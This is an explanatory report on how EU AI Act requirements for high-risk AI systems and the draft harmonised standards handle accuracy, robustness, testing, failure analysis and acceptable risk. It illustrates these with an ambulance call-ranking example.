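*Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition of April 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology institutes. This duty is weak because it has no deadline, and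 the rules for high-risk systems will apply whether or not any benchmark exists.

The robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures against them. One option is redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. For instance, a lift could have a second, simpler sensor, or doors that reopen whenever the camera stops working.

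If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operation. The provider must also deal with any loops that remain. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of people it recommended will learn little about the people it wrongly rejected.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it also requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to faults. Taken literally, the second phrase would require a provider to keep adding backup sensors as long as each one helped a little. Article 8 of the Act makes a milder reading more plausible, since it ties all the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A robustness standard will still need some rule for when a provider may stop adding protections.

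The cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with several kinds of attack specific to AI:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training;
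- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality.

The list also includes "model flaws", which is broad enough to cover weaknesses that nobody introduced deliberately. The provider has to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, so a standard that covered only prevention would leave part of the paragraph without a presumption of conformity.

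### Test procedures and records

*Article 17*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. Point (d) of its first paragraph requires procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, and the provider must specify how often it will carry them out. Article 9 sets the purpose of the tests.

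Under point (e), if a provider does not apply the harmonised standards in full, or they do not cover every requirement, it must document what it will do instead. Smaller companies may have simpler quality systems, but only if they keep the rigour needed to comply. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following their own sector's governance rules. They still need the risk management system, and therefore the tests that go with it.

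The Act's rules on evidence are more concrete. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's edition of May 2026, lists the contents of the technical documentation, which must include:

- the testing and validation procedures, and the main characteristics of the data used;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and for potentially discriminatory impacts;
- the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
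- the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system;
- the system for evaluating performance after release.

The signature makes a named person accountable for each report. The explanation of the metrics is probably more useful to an inspector, because a provider can keep perfect records of a test that measured the wrong thing.

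These requirements may not apply in full to every regulated product. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law listed in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent protection. A lift manufacturer, for example, would benefit only if the Commission found equivalent protection in lift law.

### Failure analysis without the name

A failure mode is a particular way a component can fail, such as a camera freezing on its last image. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. The Act does not use the term "failure-mode analysis", but the Commission mentioned failure modes and effects in its draft guidelines on classification.

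Several duties nevertheless require much of the same work. A provider has to consider how its system might fail in order to identify foreseeable risks under Article 9, and has to know which faults can occur in order to protect against them under Article 15. The cybersecurity paragraph adds failures caused by attackers. Annex IV requires a written account of "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and of the sources of risk. After release, the provider must use monitoring data to evaluate new risks and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, so it must also study failures that have already happened.

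The Act does not require anyone to analyse a system component by component, and for some systems that would be the wrong first step. A hiring tool might work exactly as its designers intended and still reject applicants with career gaps caused by illness. Article 9 covers this harm even though no component has failed, so a standard that offered only a method for finding faulty components would cover just part of the article.

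### What the Commission asked for

The adopted request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which expires on 28 February 2027. Its second annex requires the standards to give technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance and, "where applicable", methods for verification, validation and testing, along with objectively verifiable criteria. The specifications may be based on technology, process or methodology. A standard can therefore satisfy the request by giving providers a method for setting a limit rather than the limit itself.

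| Provision of the Act | What the Commission requested | Standard meant to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | A continuous risk management process covering every element of the article, with risk understood as the probability and severity of harm | prEN 18228 (public enquiry from May 2026) |
| Article 15, accuracy | Rules for selecting, declaring, measuring and validating metrics and levels; specific metrics for certain systems where justified | prEN 18229-4 (project registered August 2026) |
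| Article 15, robustness | Specifications for every element of the paragraph, including faults, redundancy and feedback loops | prEN 18229-5 (project registered August 2026) |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | Specifications for every element of the paragraph, taking account of the Cyber Resilience Act | prEN 18282 (public enquiry from May 2026) |
| Article 17 | A quality management system, including test procedures and monitoring after release | EN 18286 (cited October 2026) |
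| Article 11 and Annex IV | No separate standard; the other standards must cover technical documentation fully | Mainly EN 18286 |
| Article 43 | Procedures for assessment by the provider itself and by an outside body | prEN 18285 (in development, July 2026) |

The Commission gave its fullest instructions on accuracy. It defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. For example, if something blocks a lift's doors in one closing out of 1,000, a system that never reports an obstruction is correct 99.9% of the time but fails at its task. A provider that follows the Commission's definition would have to choose a metric that reveals this failure, such as the share of real obstructions that the system detects.

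The request's specific instructions on robustness, by contrast, only require the standard to cover everything in the relevant paragraph of Article 15. Its drafters have little to guide them beyond the Act's wording and the request's general rules.

The European Commission's January 2025 draft request also wanted the conformity assessment standard to include criteria for judging the competence of the people who carry out assessments, but the adopted request omits them. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own systems, and without these criteria the standard need not specify what their staff should know about testing before they declare a system compliant.

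Other rules prevent a standard from overstating which legal requirements it covers. Annex Z of the standard, which links its clauses to the Act, must also list the requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. A clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering the requirement itself. The European Commission also told the drafters to treat the ten areas as one system and to make the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity standards coherent with one another. Improving one of these three properties can harm another. For example, a filter that blocks suspicious inputs may also block unusual but genuine ones.

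### What a standard must fix and what it can leave to the provider

The request covers systems as different as exam-marking software and gas boilers, and the Commission accepted that the standards could not consider every intended purpose. They must at least offer a range of technical solutions and options for providers to choose from. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, had already published a brief in 2024, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which suggested what standards in the ten areas should define and what they need not prescribe. The brief gives its authors' views and has no legal force, but JRC staff later helped the Commission review the drafts.

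The JRC expected standards on risk to specify the process, the outcomes to achieve and the criteria that providers must observe when they test a protective measure. It did not expect them to prescribe a treatment for every system. For accuracy, a standard can let the provider choose the metric and threshold, but it must require the provider to demonstrate that these choices are appropriate and effective. A robustness standard should define the conditions and environments in which providers have to measure robustness, but it need not list every technique.

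The approach to security is similar. New attacks appear constantly, so the JRC thought standards should set security objectives and explain how to test whether systems meet them, even where the standards cannot mandate particular defences. It wanted these objectives to apply mainly to the whole system, because defences inside a machine learning model cannot be expected to work perfectly. For example, if an attacker can sometimes fool the lift's camera, a pressure sensor on the door edge may still protect passengers.

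A robustness standard written in this way might require the lift-door provider to test in dim light, with a dirty lens and after a power cut. It might also prescribe how to choose the number of trials and report the results. The provider would choose its own metric and limit, and would have to justify both by the standard's method. If the standard merely required "suitable tests under relevant conditions", the provider would also have to choose the method, and following the standard would add little to what the Act already requires.

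Neither the Act nor the request specifies how many failures to detect a hand are acceptable, or how much further effort would make a system "as resilient as possible". When she opened her inquiry, the European Ombudsman observed that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission asked for metrics and suitably defined levels "where justified", so the standards bodies can set numerical limits for particular kinds of system, or decide that a limit is not justified and leave it to each provider.

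The Commission limited the methods that drafters can be expected to include by defining the state of the art as good practice based on consolidated findings. This does not necessarily include experimental research. The definition protects providers from having to adopt every new defence, but it also allows a standard to satisfy the request while omitting a promising test for a known weakness, if that test is not yet accepted practice.

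### How the Commission judges a draft

The JRC listed six characteristics that the standards should have:

- They address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
- They focus on AI systems and products throughout their life.
- They are prescriptive and clear enough to apply.
- They work across sectors, with additional rules for particular sectors or technologies where necessary.
- They reflect the state of the art, including systems built on general-purpose models.
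- They fit together and deal with trade-offs between requirements.

The demand for prescriptive standards is partly legal, because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. But the JRC warned that a large number of requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open-ended.

For its formal review, the Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for standards of all kinds. As the European Commission described it to the Ombudsman, the checklist includes these criteria:

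- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that they can demonstrate compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.
- The standard does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.

Standards for ordinary products often fall short of these criteria. *The Annex Z* (2024), a CEN training presentation for standards committees, gives figures from 636 reports that outside consultants wrote with the same checklist between October 2023 and June 2024. In 28% of the reports, the consultants found that the tests were not reproducible and appropriate. This was the second most common serious fault, after failing to match clauses properly to legal requirements (42%). In 16%, the draft did not show that its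 authors had considered all the relevant risks. The reports covered subjects such as machinery, electrical equipment and toys, where laboratories have decades of experience, much more than in the field JTC 21 is working in.

Reproducibility will be harder to achieve for AI than for the toy cylinder test. If two laboratories test the same lift-door system with different sets of images, they will probably measure different miss rates. The standard could supply the images, but then providers might train their systems to pass that particular test. It could instead prescribe how to collect the images, which would make the procedure repeatable, but the results would still vary somewhat.

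The criterion about products creates a different problem, because Article 17 sets requirements for the provider's organisation, including its resources and staff responsibilities. A quality management standard cannot cover the article without setting requirements for the company. The Commission still cited EN 18286, so it presumably does not apply the criterion literally to quality management. The criterion makes more sense for accuracy and robustness, because a company could have well-trained testers and careful procedures and still sell a system that misses hands.

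The ban on interpretation is also hard to follow, because a standard has to make "appropriate level of accuracy" precise enough to test, and that is difficult without taking a view on what the phrase means. Drafters can reduce the difficulty by prescribing a method for choosing the level, which may be one reason process requirements appeal to them. But if two competent providers could use the method and reach very different levels for the same use, it still allows the arbitrary choices that the checklist also rules out.

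### The review of February 2025

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards. The European Commission later named three main problems:

- the level of detail, or granularity, of the technical requirements;
- the way the standards worked together;
- their structure and scope.

It did not specify whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. Given the checklist and the request's demand for verifiable criteria, the complaint was more likely that they were too general to test against. The problems with how the standards fitted together also matter for safety. If the risk management standard left the choice of test conditions to the robustness standard, and the robustness standard relied on the risk analysis to settle it, a provider could follow both and never test its camera in the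 dark.

The review covers drafts that the experts have since revised, some of them heavily, so it cannot show whether the 2026 versions have the same faults.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable

The European Commission's request allows the European standards to build only on international standards whose definitions and objectives are compatible with the Act. This condition applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, even though adopting it for Article 17 would have saved time.

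The European Commission found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the overall objective of the management system. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The JRC had found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI.

These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same fault. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects a few hundred disabled applicants a year. Few of them will learn why, so complaints are rare, and the company still fills its vacancies. A company that considers only its own objectives might therefore rate the risk as low. Under Article 9, it has to count the harm to the applicants whether or not they complain. A company can make fairness to applicants one of its objectives, but a standard that leaves this choice to the company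 cannot guarantee the protection the Act requires.

The difference also affects testing, because a provider chooses its metrics and thresholds according to the risks it wants to control. The first company might measure how quickly the tool fills vacancies, while the Act would lead it to measure wrongful rejections among disabled applicants. The JRC considered some of the technical and organisational clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 relevant and suggested that a European standard could refer to them. A company that already follows the international standard may therefore be able to keep some of its procedures, but it will need to redo its risk assessment around the people its system affects.

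## Failure analysis: finding out how a system could cause harm

Failure analysis means finding out how a system could hurt someone before it does. Providers have to start with it because they can only test for failures they have thought of. The rules will come from prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard, published for enquiry as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). ETUC reported that the experts finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The public enquiry began on 7 May 2026. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German comment period ran until 11 November. The text may still change.

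Anyone can read the draft's contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions for free. The requirements for providers are in the full text, which DIN sells from €173.40. For clauses 6 and 7, on risk analysis and risk evaluation, the free part includes only the headings and the vocabulary.

Annex III of the Act, under access to essential services, lists AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. To illustrate failure analysis, suppose an ambulance control room uses one that listens to each call, estimates its urgency and puts the waiting calls in order. A human dispatcher works down the list and can change it.

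### From hazard to harm

The draft divides the route to harm into four links:

- A hazard is a potential source of harm. Software that underrates some urgent calls is a hazard even on a day when nobody makes such a call.
- A risk scenario is the course of events that leads from the hazard towards harm. For example, a woman reports her husband's collapse so calmly that the software puts her call ninth, and the dispatcher takes eight others first.
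- A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Here, the husband is in cardiac arrest and no ambulance is on its way.
- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. In this case it would be brain damage or death.

The meaning given here for "risk scenario" is an inference, because the free part of the draft uses the term only in headings. Safety engineers use similar terms. Haugen and Rausand's course slides, *Risk Assessment*, define a hazardous event as the first event in a sequence that leads to harm unless someone controls it. The textbook chapter *Development of Accident Scenarios* uses "scenario" for the whole sequence, from that event to its undesired consequences. The draft lists the hazardous situation and the harm separately, so its scenario may end before the harm occurs.

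The provider can intervene at each link. Better training data would reduce the hazard. A rule that puts every unconscious patient first would interrupt the scenario. Once the husband is waiting, a dispatcher who explains chest compressions over the phone can still make harm less likely. If a neighbour arrives with a defibrillator, the hazardous situation may pass without harm.

Other standards rely on these distinctions. Under the logging draft of May 2026, a provider must evaluate hazardous situations to decide how much the system has to record. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until it can identify the harm and its cause. The logging and risk management drafts differ slightly on what counts as a hazard. Under a note in the risk management draft, cyber threats can be hazards. The logging draft cites the same definition but counts threats and vulnerabilities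 only if they are themselves a source of harm.

### Risk as probability and severity

*AI Risk Management* keeps the Act's definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

Suppose the control room receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 concern a cardiac arrest. The software ranks 20 of these too low. Dispatchers notice 15 of the errors, so five patients wait too long, and one dies who would have lived if the ambulance had come on time. The probability of a hazardous situation is 5 in 100,000 calls, and the probability that it ends in death is 1 in 5. Multiplying them gives one death per 100,000 calls. The provider can now see that halving either the software's errors or the dispatchers' oversights would save about one life every two years.

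Severity is harder to specify precisely. The draft defines it as a measure, not necessarily numerical, of a hazard's possible consequences.

Under the May text, only harm to people counts. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure is harm only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights, so the ambulance service's legal costs after a death would not count. A draft that ETUC described in February 2026 also considered impacts on organisations, markets and society at large.

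### The steps in order

Clause 6 begins with the intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material all help define it. If the provider claims in a brochure that the software works in every European language, the analysis has to cover callers who speak Maltese, even if the developers mostly had English in mind.

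The analysis then covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental and can result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A short-staffed control room might connect the ranking to automatic dispatch, or use it to decide who gets no ambulance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a questionnaire for hiring tools, in which providers list misuse scenarios separately from the risks of intended use.

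The provider then identifies which of the system's characteristics relate to risk. For the emergency software, these might include the languages it handles, whether it keeps learning, and whether dispatchers can see how certain its outputs are. It also matters who depends on the software, and according to the draft, someone can belong to a vulnerable group temporarily, for instance after a change in health. A caller who cannot speak clearly because of a stroke might qualify.

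The provider uses this information to identify hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. Annex A gives examples of each, with the related harms, and Annex B explains how they are connected. Both annexes are informative, which in a standard means they contain guidance, not requirements.

Risk estimation is the last step of clause 6. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to providers and deployers, who work from criteria that are often abstract. Under clause 7, the provider evaluates the estimated risks against acceptability criteria it has set itself.

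An omission in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the provider forgets that some callers speak through an interpreter, it will probably not look for hazards in interpreted calls or estimate their risk. It may discover the gap only from data collected after release.

### The medical device model and ISO 31000

The draft's structure closely follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers of pacemakers and infusion pumps also start with intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identify safety characteristics, hazards and hazardous situations, and estimate the risks. They then evaluate and control the risks, judge the overall residual risk, and collect information after release. The draft takes its definition of the risk management file, the set of records this work produces, directly from ISO 14971, and its definition of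 severity from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which is for people who write medical device standards.

JTC 21 added a clause on testing, a longer section on acceptability criteria and the material on fundamental rights. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how including discrimination and intrusion on privacy expands the focus of the medical standard, ISO 14971, beyond physical safety. VDE is a German electrotechnical association that also sells advice on the subject. The draft's contents list has no counterpart to two ISO 14971 headings, one on weighing benefits against risks and one on new risks that protective measures create. The full clauses may still cover both topics.

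A medical model makes sense for emergency calls, where the main danger is that a patient gets help too late. It also suits the Act better than ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. An ambulance service with a target for average response times might see the software as reducing its risk because most ambulances arrive sooner. The few patients the software ranks too low would barely affect the average. Under prEN 18228, which is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", the provider has to analyse what happens to those patients.

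Until the standard is ready, providers have to use other guidance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) bases its checks for Article 9 partly on ISO 31000 and on ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the ISO 31000 approach to AI. The non-binding *Risk management guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory authority, refers to both ISO/IEC 23894 and prEN 18228.

### Three methods for finding failures

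The draft's contents list includes no technique for finding hazards. Several are available in IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Three well-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and STPA. All three are older than current AI, and they have different weaknesses when part of the system is a learned model, which gets its behaviour from examples rather than written rules.

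In an FMEA, engineers start with a system's parts and work out the consequences of each possible failure. They also record its causes, how it could be detected and what would reduce the harm. This is thorough for a microphone or a server, but a learned model may contain billions of numerical parameters, and when it misjudges a call, usually none of them is broken. Engineers can treat the whole model as one component and list the kinds of wrong output it could give, but they can't use the method to find out which callers will trigger those outputs. They also consider failures one at a time, so they can miss two small ones that are dangerous together.

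Fault tree analysis works downwards from an unwanted event, such as a cardiac arrest patient waiting too long. The analyst asks what could cause the event and joins the causes with OR gates, where any one cause is enough, or AND gates, where all of them must occur. In the control room, the delay requires both that the software ranks the call too low and that the dispatcher fails to correct it, so an AND gate joins these two causes.

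If the causes in a fault tree are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities. In the earlier example, the software ranks 20 in 1,000 cardiac arrests too low. If dispatchers overlooked one in ten errors in a trial with randomly chosen errors, the analyst would predict that two patients in 1,000 will wait too long. The real figure was five, because dispatchers overlooked a quarter of the software's actual errors. A calm voice misleads both dispatchers and software, so they are likely to fail on the same calls. The analyst can include shared causes in the tree only if they are known, and it is often unclear what a learned model's errors have in common.

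STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for unsafe interactions and does not require anything to be broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which every part can work as designed and an accident still happens. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions and what feedback comes back.
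3. Examine each instruction for ways it could be unsafe: if it is missing, if it is given when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

The drawing of the control room might show that ambulance crews tell the dispatcher what they found, but nobody tells the provider. The software could then make the same mistake for years without anyone connecting the cases. An FMEA of the software alone would probably miss this, because the missing feedback is not a component.

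STPA does not produce probabilities, however, so a provider cannot use it to work out whether the software misjudges two calls a year or 200. Its vocabulary also differs from that of the draft standard, prEN 18228. A hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the system, which is closer to what prEN 18228 calls a hazardous situation, so a provider that uses STPA will have to translate its results into the draft's terms.

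None of the three methods can replace testing the model on many realistic calls. They can help the provider decide which calls to include, and the test results will often reveal failures to add to the analysis.

### Five ways the emergency software could fail

The table uses the columns of an FMEA but also includes failures that an analyst would be more likely to find with STPA.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
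|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software ranks a cardiac arrest too low | The training data contained few calm callers with urgent problems | The ambulance arrives late | Compare rankings with hospital and death records | Put every unconscious patient first, whatever the software's estimate |
| The software misunderstands some accents | Most training recordings came from native speakers | These callers wait longer | Compare errors and waiting times by accent and language | Pass unclear calls straight to a dispatcher |
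| The list on the screen stops updating | A server fails | New calls do not appear | Check automatically that the list is current | Sound an alarm and take calls in order of arrival |
| A patient gets worse but keeps the same rank | The software estimates urgency only once | The patient deteriorates in the queue | Review repeat calls about the same patient | Estimate again after each contact and at fixed intervals |
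| Dispatchers stop questioning the list | It is usually right, and they are busy | Wrong rankings stay in place | Run exercises that include deliberate errors | Have dispatchers judge each call before they see the estimate |

Only the frozen screen involves a broken part. The patient who gets worse is harmed by a design decision, since the software did what its specification required. The dispatchers develop their habit because the software is good, and the habit may grow stronger as the software improves.

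Using hospital records alone to detect errors would miss the worst ones, because the records cover only patients who reached a hospital. Controls can also cause new failures. If the software classifies one call in five as unclear, passing all of those calls to dispatchers could overwhelm a night shift.

### Why a single priority number misleads

Many FMEAs end with a calculation. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. The team deals with the highest numbers first. For two of the failures above, the scores might look like this:

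| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest ranked too low | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Screen stops updating | 5 | 7 | 3 | 105 |

The screen failure comes first, although it usually delays callers by a minute or two and the other failure can kill. The scores are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could just as well have labelled the top category 20 without changing the order of the categories. The cardiac arrest would then score 200 and come first, even though nothing about the calls or the software had changed.

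The other scales have the same problem. A step on the occurrence scale often represents roughly a tenfold increase in frequency, so a failure that moves from 2 to 4 may become 100 times as common while its priority number only doubles. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce only 120 different priority numbers, so quite different failures end up with the same one. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

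A provider can avoid most of this by measuring frequencies where it can and leaving severity in categories. It would then look at every failure that could kill, however rare, before the milder ones. The chapter *Definitions*, on the terminology of safety, describes a version of risk as a list with a separate value for each type of harm, where the values need not be comparable. It also warns that averages mislead if extreme events matter most. For example, a screen failure on the night of a train crash might kill ten people once in ten years, which averages one death a year.

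### Harm to fundamental rights

A provider that lists separate values still needs a way to grade each type of harm, which is difficult for fundamental rights. Suppose callers with foreign accents wait 40 seconds longer on average, but nobody's health suffers. An analysis limited to physical injury would find no harm. Under prEN 18228, the unequal treatment may still count, because interference with a right does not require "any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". The person affected does not have to know about it either. Callers cannot tell how long others waited, so the provider has to compare waiting times between groups rather than rely on complaints.

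The four links work reasonably well here. The hazard is speech recognition that handles some accents badly, the scenario is a misunderstood call, the hazardous situation is a caller waiting behind less urgent cases, and the harm is unequal treatment. The provider can also measure how often this happens.

Failure analysis is weakest at rating severity. Most people would agree that death is worse than a broken arm, but there is no similar agreement on whether a 40-second delay for 5,000 callers is worse than revealing one caller's psychiatric history to her employer. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulties of regulating AI by risk mainly to this type of risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which cites the JRC, such risks also pose new challenges for the bodies that assess conformity.

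Annex C of the draft deals with these rights, though only as guidance. (A 2025 draft of the quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, called it Annex F.) The annex's headings cover how the protection of rights varies and the criteria for acceptable interference. The draft's definitions distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to interfere with under certain conditions. They also identify rights that private organisations, as well as states, have a legal responsibility to protect.

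These categories describe how strongly the law protects a right, not how badly a system interferes with it. Privacy is a qualified right both when a dispatcher overhears a caller's address and when the caller's psychiatric history leaks.

The formula of probability and severity also fits some rights poorly. If the control room records every call without asking, it arguably interferes with privacy every time, so the probability is 100%. The recording can still be lawful if the control room has a good enough reason and records no more than it needs, but probability and severity don't measure either condition. An absolute right creates the opposite problem, because a violation is impermissible even if its probability is low, and no provider can guarantee a probability of zero.

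*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes splitting the task in two. The assessor first estimates the size of the risk in a specific scenario, considering the hazards and the measures already in place, and then weighs it against the system's benefits. For the control room, the assessor would estimate which callers wait longer and by how much, then decide whether faster service for most callers justifies the delay for some. Separating measurements from value judgements makes both easier to check, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give equal treatment.

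Another approach is to involve the people at risk. ETUC describes a December 2025 guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which recommends structured discussion of severity and likelihood with affected people or their representatives. Two groups might reach different conclusions, but an outsider could at least read their reasons. The guide concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires from certain deployers, including public bodies such as many ambulance services. A deployer may know things the provider does not, such as which languages people speak in its district. The Commission has drafted a questionnaire for these assessments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

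The standard on bias could help providers measure unequal treatment, but the risk management draft may not require them to use it. The enquiry draft lists only Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework as a normative reference, meaning a document whose content forms part of the requirements. Under this draft, one provider of emergency software might compare waiting times by accent and another only by age and sex. Both will assess their own systems, so no notified body will compare their choices before the software goes on sale.

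## Acceptable risk: who decides how safe is safe enough

Once a provider has estimated its system's risks, it must decide which are acceptable. The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, prEN 18228 *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for this decision but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The omission is deliberate, because the sentence appears in the scope, where drafters state what a standard covers. If the text does not change, a provider of software that ranks calls to an ambulance control room will have to decide for itself how many deaths from wrong rankings are acceptable.

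### What the draft requires instead of levels

The draft's section on management responsibilities requires the provider to have a policy for setting its criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the medical device standard that the draft closely follows, requires a similar policy, under which the manufacturer must base its criteria on the applicable law and standards and consider the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. For example, an ambulance software company's policy might be that no group of callers may be worse off than before the control room installed the software.

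The provider then turns the policy into criteria. "The risk of delay must be low" is not objective, because two people could disagree about whether the software meets it. An objective criterion can be checked, but it isn't necessarily strict. "At most one death per 1,000 calls" is as objective as "at most one death per 200,000 calls".

An annex of the draft gives guidance on establishing the criteria with objective evidence, which the draft defines as data supporting the existence or truth of something. Such data can come from observation, measurement or testing. The provider could find out how often dispatchers misjudge calls without the software, or how often competing products do. These figures would make a lax limit harder to defend, but they show only what is usual or achievable, so someone still has to decide whether the usual number of deaths is acceptable.

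The provider evaluates each risk after estimating it, and again after adding protective measures. It must also judge the overall residual risk, using a separate process in the draft. Suppose the provider accepts any failure that causes at most 0.25 deaths a year, and finds five failures that cause 0.2 each. All five pass, but together they cause one death a year. Without a criterion for the total, a provider could make a dangerous system look acceptable by dividing its risks into small enough ones.

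### The legal test in Article 9(5)

Article 9(5) of the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and the provider to have reduced it through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, the second requirement means that a provider that meets its own criterion for acceptable risk must still make any feasible design change that would make the system safer. Paragraph 3 softens this by limiting the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

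This mixture resulted from a disagreement between the EU institutions, which *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) analysed while the law was still under negotiation. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risk "as far as possible". It took the phrase from medical device law but left out that law's explanation that manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk.

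The Commission had also read "as far as possible" strictly before. In 2010 it objected to the European edition of ISO 14971, which treated the phrase much like "as low as reasonably practicable", a British test that lets a company consider cost. The 2012 edition stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the bodies that certify medical devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Companies kept weighing costs, but inspectors were less likely to see how. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred the Parliament's version, in which providers would have to "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable and weigh their measures against the system's benefits.

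The legislators took "technically feasible" from the Parliament's text and the limit in paragraph 3 from the Council's. They dropped the word "reasonably" from the acceptability test, along with the weighing of benefits and a clause on involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the final text as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider may stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. That would give providers a workable stopping point, but the Commission rejected the same interpretation for medical devices, and "technically feasible" does not refer to cost. Paragraph 3's reference to what is reasonable supports Teichmann's reading. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* also supports it, describing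 the Act's aim as an optimal balance between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety and rights. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

### One system under three tests

An example with invented figures shows how the choice matters in practice. Suppose the ambulance software causes one death a year in a control room that takes 100,000 calls, and the provider's engineers can improve it in three steps.

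| Measure | Extra cost per year | Deaths per year afterwards | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | – |
| Train the model on more recordings of calm callers | €50,000 | 0.50 | €100,000 |
| Add a second model that checks each ranking | €200,000 | 0.30 | €1 million |
| Build and maintain a separate model for every district | €10 million | 0.29 | €1 billion |

A provider that has to reduce risk as far as feasible must take all three steps, because its engineers know how to do them, but one that has to reduce risk only as far as reasonable can stop after the second. The third step would cost €10 million a year and prevent one death in a century, and spending the same money on ambulances would almost certainly save more people.

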